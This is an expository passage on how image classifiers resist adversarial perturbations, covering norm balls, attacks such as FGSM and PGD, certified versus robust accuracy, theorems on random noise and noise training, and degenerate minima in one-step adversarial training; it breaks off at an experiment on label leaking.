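# Robustness of image classifiers to adversarial perturbations from every direction

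## What it means to be robust in every direction

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". A classifier can label nearly all ordinary pictures correctly and still fail when a picture is changed slightly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, for every network and image they tried, a change that a person could hardly see but that made the network return a wrong label. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

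Many defences followed, most built against one known way of finding such changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Bamboo*, objected that such a defence does not guarantee protection against other attacks, and aimed to protect networks against attacks "from all directions". Taken literally, that phrase means that no small change of any kind may alter the answer, which is a severe standard. This standard is also much narrower than the everyday sense of robustness. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, for example, use the word for steady performance under new data, noise, errors and attacks.

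### Images as points, changes as arrows

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. These numbers are the coordinates of a point $x$ in a space of $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions. The classifier $f$ assigns a label to every point in that space and so divides it into regions, and the border between regions is the decision boundary.

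A perturbation $\delta$ is the list of 3,072 amounts that someone adds to the pixel values, and the altered image is $x + \delta$. Dividing $\delta$ by its length leaves its direction, which records which way the image moves and ignores how far. Brightening the whole picture evenly is one direction, and reddening a single pixel is another. The margin of an image is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. (In the older literature on support vector machines, the word usually means the smallest such distance over a whole training set. Here it belongs to one image.)

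Distance needs a ruler, and three are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i| .$$

The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ1 norm is the total size of all the changes. A norm ball of radius ε contains every perturbation whose norm is at most ε. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond.

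*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, adopted the customary radii for small colour photographs: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, numbered 0 to 255, so the ℓ∞ ball allows every value to change by up to eight levels. In ℓ2, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one value by 255 levels, or a thousand values by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Researchers pick these radii so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball, because the test makes no sense if the label changes.

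The choice of norm is part of the claim, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, and a linear classifier shows how much hangs on it. Suppose the answer depends only on the sign of a score $w^\top x + b$. A perturbation changes the score by $w^\top\delta$, so the margin is the size of the score divided by the fastest rate at which a perturbation of unit size can move it:

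$$\text{margin in } \ell_2=\frac{|w^\top x+b|}{\|w\|_2},\qquad \text{margin in } \ell_\infty=\frac{|w^\top x+b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, all equal to 1, and its score at some image is 55.4, which is about √3,072. Its ℓ2 margin is then about 1.0, twice the customary radius of 0.5, so no perturbation within that radius can change the answer. Its ℓ∞ margin at the same image is 55.4/3,072 ≈ 0.018, or 4.6 brightness levels. Lowering every value by five levels therefore changes the answer, so the classifier is not robust in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, which allows changes of up to eight levels.

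### A statement about every perturbation

All-direction robustness at an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is the statement

$$\text{for all } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon:\quad f(x+\delta)=y .$$

A single misclassified perturbation of size at most ε makes the claim of robustness at $x$ false. If the classifier is right at $x$ itself, the claim means that the margin is larger than ε. The definition must include the correct label, because otherwise a classifier that labels every image "cat" would count as perfectly robust. Some papers require only a constant label. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), for example, counts a model as robust within a set when any two points of the set receive the same label.

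Robust accuracy carries the statement from one image to a test set. It is the share of test images for which the classifier is correct under every perturbation in the ball. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of realistic size. As Croce and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard for norm balls even with single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore close in on the number from both sides. An attack, which is a procedure that searches the ball for an error, removes images from the robust set one at a time and so gives an upper bound. A proof that the classifier is correct throughout the ball secures an image for good. The share of test images with such a proof is the certified accuracy, and it gives a lower bound:

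$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

If an attack defeats the classifier on 40 of 100 images and a proof covers 35 others, robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%, because the remaining 25 images are undecided. The literature does not always separate robust accuracy from the part of it that can be proved. For instance, *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) defines "certified test error" as the share of test images for which a harmful perturbation exists, which is one minus robust accuracy, and then estimates it from provable radii.

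### When one attack fails

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, although people often treat it as proof. Two attacks recur throughout this subject, and their formulas show that each one tests only a small part of the perturbation ball.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes

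$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and $L$ is the loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and the image normally lands on a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. The formula comes from a straight-line approximation, $L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla_x L^\top\delta$, which is largest over the ℓ∞ ball when each coordinate of δ is ε times the sign of the corresponding gradient entry.

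For logistic regression, a linear model, FGSM finds the true worst case despite the approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25. But a deep network's loss is curved, so the gradient at $x$ may not point towards the part of the ball where the loss is highest.

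Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one long step with many short ones. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for the ℓ∞ ball, each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

The attack starts at $x$ or at a random point in the ball. At each step, it computes the gradient at its current position and moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If the step takes the image outside the ball, the projection Π returns it to the ball. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping any value that differs from its original by more than ε. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, it can follow a curved loss, and restarting it from many random points covers more of the ball.

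Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a search, and it may miss adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues presented strong evidence that PGD works well, but they allowed that there might be isolated points of much higher loss that it had not found. A failed attack shows that the classifier was correct at the points the attack visited, but not that it is correct under all perturbations.

### When random directions are harmless

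The other common substitute for robustness in every direction is average robustness to random noise. An image can keep its label under almost all random noise and still be misclassified after a perturbation of similar size chosen by search. Szegedy and colleagues tested three networks for handwritten digits that misclassified 2.0% to 2.1% of clean test images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel raised the error rate only to between 2.2% and 2.6%, but perturbations of about the same size, found by search against each network, raised it to 100%.

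The linear classifier from before shows where the difference comes from. If each of the 3,072 values moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes to the score mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 1.7. If someone instead chooses each sign to lower the score, it falls by 96. The score started at 55.4, so the chosen signs take it well below zero, while random signs typically move it less than a thirtieth of the way to zero. Real networks have curved boundaries, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that when the curvature is small enough, the distance to an error along a random direction is still typically around √d times the margin, or about 55 times for a 32 by 32 colour image.

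The average-case claim has a precise form of its own. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark for this weaker property, define the probabilistic robustness of an image as

$$\Pr_{\delta\sim P}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where $P$ is a distribution of perturbations inside the ball. One minus this quantity is the failure share, the fraction of perturbations that lead to an error. All-direction robustness forces the failure share to zero under every such distribution. A failure share close to zero, on the other hand, puts no limit on how near the closest error lies.

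The number is also meaningless unless $P$ is specified. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested a network on images of colorectal tissue with simulated camera faults. It scored 77% under changes in colour saturation and 40% under motion blur, compared with 91% on clean images. They argue that such averages suit medicine better than the worst case does, because camera faults are not designed to cause a wrong diagnosis. That argument is fair only when no attacker chooses the perturbation.

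### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, $x$ and $y$, both zero. The classifier labels this image correctly and errs only where $x$ exceeds 1 or $y$ exceeds 0.8. A perturbation of length 0.9 along the $x$ axis reaches (0.9, 0), where the classifier is still correct, but one of the same length along the $y$ axis reaches (0, 0.9), where it is wrong. Testing only along $x$ would therefore find no errors at radius 0.9, although the classifier is robust in every direction only up to its margin of 0.8.

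FGSM can reproduce the engineer's mistake automatically. Suppose the loss rises steadily towards $x = 1$ but stays flat in $y$ until just below $y = 0.8$. The gradient at the origin then has no $y$ component, so the sign step with ε = 0.9 lands on (0.9, 0) and the attack fails. PGD started from the origin would move along the same axis and fail too. Only a random start near $y = 0.8$ would give PGD a gradient in $y$ to follow.

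Random testing does better here. About 15% of perturbations of length exactly 0.9 cause an error, so testing a few dozen random directions at that length would almost certainly expose the fault. If the engineer instead draws points evenly from the whole disc, the error rate drops to about 2%, because most of the disc is too close to the origin to cause an error.

This success depends on having only two dimensions. If the image had 3,070 more pixel values and the classifier ignored them all, the margin would still be 0.8, and someone who knew the right direction would still need a perturbation only slightly longer than that. But a random direction in 3,072 dimensions spreads its length over all the coordinates, so its component along $y$ is almost always tiny. The share of perturbations of length 0.9 that cause an error falls below one in $10^{1000}$, so random testing would in practice never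 find one.

### What each kind of evidence can support

A proof about a class of classifiers holds for every member of the class, including networks nobody has yet trained. The proof depends on assumptions, such as a limit on how sharply the decision boundary bends, and someone has to check separately whether a given network meets them.

To compare training methods, researchers train similar networks on images perturbed by FGSM, random noise or PGD, and then attack them all. The results can show that one method makes a network harder to attack than another, but only on that dataset and against those attacks. The choice of attack matters because a network trained on FGSM images may withstand FGSM but fail against PGD.

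A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered image and see the error. An unsuccessful attack may have missed a perturbation that works, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Testing random perturbations estimates how often the classifier fails on the distribution they were drawn from, within a margin of statistical error. These tests can support a claim about robustness to ordinary noise, but not to an adversary.

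Only certificates can establish robustness in every direction for a particular image, norm and radius, whether they rest on the majority answer over many noisy copies of the image or on bounds for the network's outputs. However, as Cohen and colleagues explain, the methods that scale best may fail to certify an image even when no harmful perturbation exists, so low certified accuracy can reflect either a weak proof method or a weak classifier.

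## What proofs say about random directions, worst directions and noise training

A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so the shortest perturbation that reaches it runs along its normal, the direction perpendicular to it. For an image with an ℓ2 margin of 0.5, that perturbation has length 0.5. A perturbation not along the normal moves partly parallel to the boundary. For a random direction, how much of the movement is typically parallel depends only on the number of dimensions.

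Let $u$ be a direction, a list of $d$ numbers whose squares add up to 1, and rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the normal. If $u$ is drawn uniformly from the sphere of all directions, every squared component has the same average, $1/d$. The component along the normal is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.018 for $d = 3{,}072$. Much larger components are extremely rare, because the chance that the component exceeds $t$ is at most $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and nearly every proof about random noise uses it.

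In so many dimensions the component follows a bell curve almost exactly, so it exceeds 2.33 standard deviations in 1% of draws. Noise of length $r$ therefore causes errors 1% of the time when $2.33\,r/\sqrt d = 0.5$, or $r\approx 12$. The worst perturbation needs a length of only 0.5. At length 2, four times the margin, random noise causes an error less than once in $10^{40}$ draws.

### From an error rate to a distance

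The same calculation works backwards. Suppose an engineer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and finds that the classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies. Along the normal, the noise is a single Gaussian variable with deviation σ, whatever the dimension, and the classifier errs when that variable exceeds the margin $D$. If $Z$ is a standard bell-curve variable and $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that it falls below $t$, then

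$$\mu=\Pr(\sigma Z>D)=1-\Phi(D/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the margin is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. This margin does not depend on the dimension $d$, but the typical length of the noise, $\sigma\sqrt d$, does. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that such noise has a typical length of only 0.17 in three dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions it is about 5.5, so the noisy copies lie more than twenty times as far away as the nearest error.

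The formula is called the half-space relation because the errors fill everything on the far side of a plane. It is exact only for a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues tested how well it fits neural networks for CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs). For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line for a linear model, so the errors PGD found were about as close as the formula predicts from the error rate in noise, and a strangely shaped boundary is not needed to explain them.

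The agreement is only approximate, because PGD may miss the nearest error. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies, which puts the poodle region at a distance of about 0.246 if its border is flat. PGD aimed at that label found an error at 0.189. An attack allowed to end on any label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The mismatch can also go the other way. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, became more robust to small perturbations but did not improve in noise, because its boundary is far from flat.

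### Noise that is mostly random

Alongside the √d result for random noise, Fawzi and colleagues analysed an intermediate case in 2016, in which an attacker can perturb the image only along combinations of $m$ randomly chosen directions. For a linear classifier, the attacker can use only the part of the unit normal that lies in the subspace spanned by those directions. That part has length about $\sqrt{m/d}$, so the shortest successful perturbation is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the margin. With 3,072 dimensions and an attacker who controls 31 of them, about 1%, the factor is about ten, compared with about 55 for a single random direction.

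The exact theorem states that the length of the shortest perturbation in the subspace lies between $\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{d/m}$ and $\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{d/m}$ times the margin. The constants $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $m$ and on the accepted chance of failure, set by the parameter δ. With δ at 5%, both constants lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once $m$ reaches 250. For a single random direction, the bounds are about 0.3 and 33 times $\sqrt d$ times the margin, because one direction can happen to run almost parallel to the boundary.

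For a curved boundary, Fawzi and colleagues needed a measure of bending. At each point of the boundary between two classes, find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays inside one class's region, and do the same on the other side. The curvature κ is one divided by the smallest radius that this procedure gives anywhere on the boundary. A plane has κ = 0, because balls of any size fit. The $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule survives, with somewhat wider constants, if

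$$\kappa\,D\;\le\;\frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the image to that boundary. Only boundaries between pairs of classes have to satisfy this, so sharp corners where several classes meet do no harm.

The condition is mild for large subspaces and very strict for single directions. At a δ of 5%, the balls need a radius of about 60 times the margin when the attacker controls a tenth of 3,072 dimensions. For one random direction, they need a radius of about 17 million times the margin, which in practice means a flat boundary.

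κ is hard to compute for a deep network, so Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks. For one of the three, the bending visible in the slice met the condition for $m$ as small as a thousandth of $d$. They also tested the rule directly on four networks, with 1,000 images each. The measured perturbations averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted size for subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension. They also restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and resized at random, and found one that was too faint to see but changed the network's label to "pineapple".

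### Does any error rate force errors nearby?

Other proofs make assumptions about the data but none about the boundary. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes the common idea that, however you divide a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube into a few pieces of reasonable size, most points will lie close to a piece other than their own. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape of a given volume has the fewest points near it. For Gaussian noise, that shape is a half-space.

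It follows that if a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ of an error. This is the same distance as in the half-space formula, but here it is an upper limit for every classifier. The limit applies to the noisy copies, and the clean image at their centre can be much farther from an error. Suppose a classifier errs only on points more than 5.71 away from the clean image. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, about 1% of noisy copies land in that region, and a typical copy lies only 0.17 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23. The clean image has a margin of 5.71, whereas a flat boundary with the same error rate would give it a margin of 0.23.

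Conclusions about clean data depend on how the data are distributed. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used a synthetic dataset whose distribution is known. Its points lie on two concentric spheres in $n$ dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point came from. They proved that if a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt n$. This distance is greatest when the errors form a cap around one pole. Even then, in 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches down to a height of about 0.10 above the equator, and most of the remaining surface also lies near the equator, so most points are close to an error.

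Gilmer and colleagues then trained a network on 50 million such points and found no errors among 20 million test points. PGD, restricted to moving along the sphere, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the two closest were 1.25 apart. The distance of 0.18 is consistent with the formula, by which the average distance is at most about 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million.

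The proof assumes a nonzero error rate, but a model can reach zero error on this dataset. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, so that they could tell from its coefficients whether it made any errors. With unlimited training points, it learned to make no errors and had no adversarial examples. With a million points, the coefficients were wrong along 325 of 500 axes, yet the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$, because the effects of the wrong coefficients cancel out for a typical point.

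Real images are also much less evenly spread than points on a sphere. MNIST digits vary a lot along a few directions and very little along others. Gilmer and colleagues placed a hypothetical set of errors far out along the direction of greatest variation. The set covered 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A classifier on MNIST could therefore become several times more robust without making fewer ordinary mistakes, and no theorem that ignores how the classifier works can explain the gap.

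Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, chose an assumption meant to suit photographs better. They supposed that a generator turns $k$ independent Gaussian numbers into an image, and that it is smooth: a change of size $t$ in those numbers moves the image by at most $Lt$. If no label covers more than half the images, then for any classifier at all, the share of images whose label some perturbation of length η can change is at least

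$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)} .$$

At η = 2L the share is at least 83%. The images are scaled to a typical length of about $\sqrt k$, so a perturbation of this size is small whenever $L$ is much smaller than $\sqrt k$.

This theorem is hard to read as a proof that robustness is impossible. It covers every change of label, whether or not the change is an error, and the altered image is one that the generator can produce. Even a flawless classifier has to change its answer somewhere between a cat and a dog, so the theorem applies to it too. In effect, the theorem limits how far apart the classes can be. Fawzi and colleagues accepted the consequence that if people really do resist small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with a great many inputs.

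The bound is also far above what networks achieve. For CIFAR-10, with a generator that takes 100 numbers, it implies that a perturbation of a tenth of the typical image length is enough to fool a classifier on a quarter of the images. The measured figure was 0.2% of the image length for a network trained on PGD examples and about 0.02% for ordinary networks. The theorem would allow a network fifty times more robust than the PGD-trained one, so it cannot explain that network's fragility.

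*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) treats images as points in the unit cube, where every pixel value runs from 0 to 1, rather than as outputs of a generator. It proves that most images have adversarial examples at a fairly small ℓ2 distance, provided that no class is too concentrated in one part of the cube. Photographs may well fail this condition, since points drawn uniformly at random from the cube look like static. The paper acknowledges that its general bound for ℓ∞ perturbations becomes uninformative in high dimensions, so the bound doesn't establish whether adversarial examples exist within the usual radius of 8/255.

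Other theorists have made assumptions about the network instead. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* studies networks with random weights, and it cites proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that adversarial examples exist in trained two-layer networks.

### How many noisy copies it takes

If random noise so rarely reaches the boundary, training on noisy copies may do little to push the boundary away. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) calculated how little it does in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* They start with a training set $S$ of two classes that a plane can separate. A classifier's training margin is its smallest margin at any image in $S$, and γ* is the largest training margin that a plane can achieve. They then add a set $S'$ of artificial points and accept any plane that classifies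 every point in $S$ and $S'$ correctly. Points on the plane count as correct, so without added points an accepted plane can touch a training image and have a training margin of zero. Rajput and colleagues ask what training margin is guaranteed for every accepted plane.

With fewer than $d+1$ added points, the guaranteed margin is zero. A plane in $d$ dimensions has $d$ weights and an offset, and so few points cannot determine them all, so the plane can still be tilted until it touches a training image. For small colour photographs, the minimum is 3,073 points. If the engineer already knows the best plane, $d+1$ points are also enough. The engineer can put $d$ points with one label on that plane and one point with the other label in the middle of them. Only the best plane then fits, and the guaranteed margin is γ*, the largest that any choice of points can guarantee.

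This trick has little practical use, because someone who knows the best plane doesn't need the added points. The result is less favourable for ordinary augmentation, which makes small changes to the training images. Rajput and colleagues place the images of one class along a parabola, so far apart that the tangent at each image passes more than a distance $r$ from all the others. If an engineer adds points within $r$ of every image except one, the tangent at that image still classifies every point correctly but leaves the image no margin. For some datasets, therefore, every image of a class needs its own added copy.

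The central results concern spherical noise augmentation. Every added point is a training image plus a random vector of length $r$, with the label unchanged. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the guaranteed training margin is at most

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln|S'|+2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}} .$$

The proof uses the concentration bound from the start of this section's linear example. It considers only how far each noise vector moves an image towards the best plane. The chance that one vector moves it further than $t$ is at most $e^{-dt^2/(2r^2)}$, so the chance that any of the $|S'|$ vectors does is at most $|S'|$ times that. Setting this bound to δ and solving for $t$ gives the expression above. If no copy moves further than $t$, the engineer can move the best plane towards one class until it is only $t$ from the nearest image, and it will still classify every noisy copy correctly.

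Suppose the engineer makes 1,000 noisy copies of each of 50,000 images, 50 million points in all, with $d = 3{,}072$ and δ = 0.01. The numerator is 2 × 17.7 + 2 × 4.6 ≈ 44.7, and the square root of 44.7/3,072 is about 0.12, so the guaranteed margin is at most 0.12$r$. Making ten times as many copies raises this limit only to 0.13$r$, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of points. Raising it to $r/2$ requires a numerator of 768, which takes about $10^{165}$ points.

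A guaranteed margin of 0.5 with 50 million copies requires noise of length $r$ at least 4.1, about eight times the margin. But noise that is too long can put copies of one class among those of the other, so that no plane separates them. Rajput and colleagues prove this for two images a distance 2γ* apart. With at least $16d$ copies of one image and noise of length at least about $15\sqrt d$ times γ*, separation fails with probability at least $1-2e^{-d/6}$. The copies surround the other image, so any plane that keeps them all on one side misclassifies it.

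Somewhat below $\sqrt d$ times γ*, separation is safe. For $N$ added points, the stated condition is

$$r\;\le\;\gamma^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{\beta\ln N}}\qquad\text{with }\beta>1 .$$

The published proof loses a factor of two when it applies the concentration bound, so its argument requires β > 2, but the dependence on $d$ and $N$ stays the same. Applying the bound directly shows that with 50 million copies and noise of about 8γ*, the best plane still classifies every copy correctly with about 99% probability. The theorems don't determine what happens between that noise level and about 830γ*, the proven point of failure in 3,072 dimensions.

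In the favourable range just below the limit, noise training comes with a real guarantee. If each image has $N$ copies, and $N$ is at least some constant multiple of $d$, then with high probability every fitting plane has a training margin of at least

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/d)}{d}}\;r .$$

With enough copies, the solid figure with those copies as its corners contains a ball around the original image. A plane with all the copies on one side cannot cut through that figure, so it must stay outside the ball. About $d^2$ copies per image are enough to secure a fixed fraction of γ*, whereas shorter noise would need exponentially many.

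Even a polynomial number of copies can be very large. Making $d^2$ noisy copies of each of 50,000 small photographs, with $d = 3{,}072$, produces about $4.7\times10^{11}$ points, and with noise of 7γ* the guaranteed margin is about an eighth of γ*. With only 1,000 copies per image, the theorem gives no guarantee, because 1,000 points in 3,072 dimensions cannot enclose any ball. Tightly clustered data need fewer points, because copies around a few representatives of each cluster are enough.

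### Classifiers that bend

Neural networks do not separate classes with planes, and if the classifier is unrestricted, added points guarantee nothing, because a sufficiently flexible boundary can pass between an image and its nearest copy. Rajput and colleagues therefore study "respectful" classifiers. If a group of training points with the same label fits inside a ball of radius ρ (ε in their notation), a ρ-respectful classifier gives that label to every point in the group's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the group. At ρ = 0 this rule excludes no classifier that fits the training data, and larger values exclude more. Every plane that fits the data obeys the rule at any ρ. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, obeys it when ρ is less than half the distance between the classes.

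The minimum number of added points rises to at least $d+1$ per class, and if the points must stay near the training images, some datasets need $d+1$ per image. For 50,000 small photographs, this comes to about 154 million points, three times the 50 million in the earlier example. The noise must also be no longer than ρ, because otherwise, for some datasets, no set of added points guarantees any margin. When the noise is short enough, $d+1$ well-placed points around each image guarantee a positive margin.

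Most of the linear results for random noise also hold for respectful classifiers. If a plane can separate the original data, even the classifiers that respect groups of every size have the same guaranteed margin as planes, over the same range of $r$. Separation again fails when $r$ is around $\sqrt d$ times γ*. If no plane can separate the data, the same margin formula holds when $r$ is at most ρ. Respectful classifiers with that margin are guaranteed to exist when ρ is below a quarter of the distance between the classes.

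Rajput and colleagues also showed that the formula is nearly the best possible in this case. For a training set of two images, some respectful classifier fits all the noisy copies and has a margin of only a constant times $r\sqrt{\ln(2N/d)/d}$. They did not settle whether the corresponding result for planes is equally tight. How far these results apply to real networks depends on whether the networks are respectful. Rajput and colleagues cite observations that networks often keep the same label along straight lines between images of one class, but the definition of respectful is stricter because it covers whole solid figures.

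### The worst fit and the usual fit

All these guarantees concern the worst classifier that fits the data, and training does not pick the worst one. The difference can be large, for example when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes. Gradient descent keeps increasing the weights after every point is on the correct side of the plane. Each point's contribution to the loss then shrinks exponentially with its distance from the plane, so late in training almost all of the gradient comes from the closest points. As a result, the plane slowly turns towards the one with the largest margin.

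Gradient descent on the original images alone therefore approaches γ*, although the first theorem of Rajput and colleagues does not guarantee a margin above zero in that case. Noisy copies cannot improve on this, since γ* is the largest margin any plane can achieve. For a deep network, no comparable argument controls distances between images, and the network may end up anywhere between the worst fit and the best. The limit of 0.12$r$ means only that fitting all 50 million noisy copies is not, by itself, evidence of a margin above 0.12$r$. A network trained on those copies may still have a larger margin, but that has to be tested by experiment.

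### Noise as a penalty on slope

An older result describes what noise training does on average, with fresh noise at every step in place of a fixed set of copies. Rajput and colleagues credit it to Bishop, who showed in 1995 that training with noise is equivalent, in expectation, to Tikhonov regularization: training on clean data with an added penalty that favours smoother functions. For a linear score $w^\top x+b$ trained to match a target $y$ under squared error, the equivalence takes one line to derive. Let $e=w^\top x+b-y$ be the error on the clean image, and let $z$ be noise drawn evenly from the sphere of radius $r$. Then

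$$\mathbb E\,(e+w^\top z)^2=e^2+\frac{r^2}{d}\,\|w\|_2^2 ,$$

because $w^\top z$ averages zero and its square averages $r^2\|w\|_2^2/d$. The noise has become a penalty on the steepness of the score. For a curved network and small noise, the squared length of the gradient takes the place of $\|w\|_2^2$. A further term involves the network's curvature multiplied by its error, and on average this term disappears where the output matches the mean target.

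The penalty does help against the worst direction, since a score with a small gradient changes slowly whichever way the image moves. However, it is weak. Training on the worst perturbation of length $r$ would replace the average by

$$(|e|+r\|w\|_2)^2=e^2+2r|e|\,\|w\|_2+r^2\|w\|_2^2 ,$$

whose last term is $d$ times the penalty from random noise. For small colour photographs that is a factor of 3,072, and random noise has to be $\sqrt d$, or about 55, times as long to make up for it.

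## Experiments with training on a single attack direction

FGSM adversarial training replaces the random perturbations of noise training with a quickly computed estimate of the worst one. Each step computes FGSM examples against the current weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the true worst case, so training on that one direction covers all the others. For a neural network, this holds only if the gradient is roughly the same throughout the ball, and training itself can make the gradient vary there.

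### How a network can weaken the attack

FGSM training requires a low loss at one point of the ball, and the attack chooses that point using the network's own gradient. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a flexible network can meet this requirement in two ways. Either the loss is low everywhere in the ball, as intended, or

$$L(\theta,x_{\text{FGSM}},y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

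which means that the FGSM example is harmless while much worse perturbations remain. They called the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

A very small bend in the loss is enough to produce it. Suppose an attacker may change one pixel value by an amount $t$ between −1 and 1, and the classifier is correct wherever its score $s(t)=0.5-t$ is positive. The score falls as $t$ rises, so FGSM steps to $t=1$, where the score is −0.5 and the answer is wrong. Training could remove the error by raising the score over the whole range. But it could also add a ripple:

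$$s(t)=0.5-t+0.1\sin(20t).$$

The ripple changes the score by at most 0.1, but the slope at $t=0$ is now −1 + 2 = +1, so FGSM steps the other way, to $t=-1$, where the score is about 1.4. The attack finds no error, although every $t$ above about 0.48 still causes one.

Tramèr and colleagues found evidence of this in real networks. Undefended networks easily classified one-step examples computed against adversarially trained networks. If training had only made the network resistant to strong examples, those examples should still have fooled other networks. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reported that after FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the average loss was far higher on PGD examples than on FGSM examples, whereas after PGD training the two stayed close.

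### Label leaking

The first large experiment showed how little one-step training can achieve. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They perturbed half of the 32 images in each batch with one step towards the network's least probable label. They varied the step size at random up to 16 brightness levels, because networks trained at a single size became robust only at that size.

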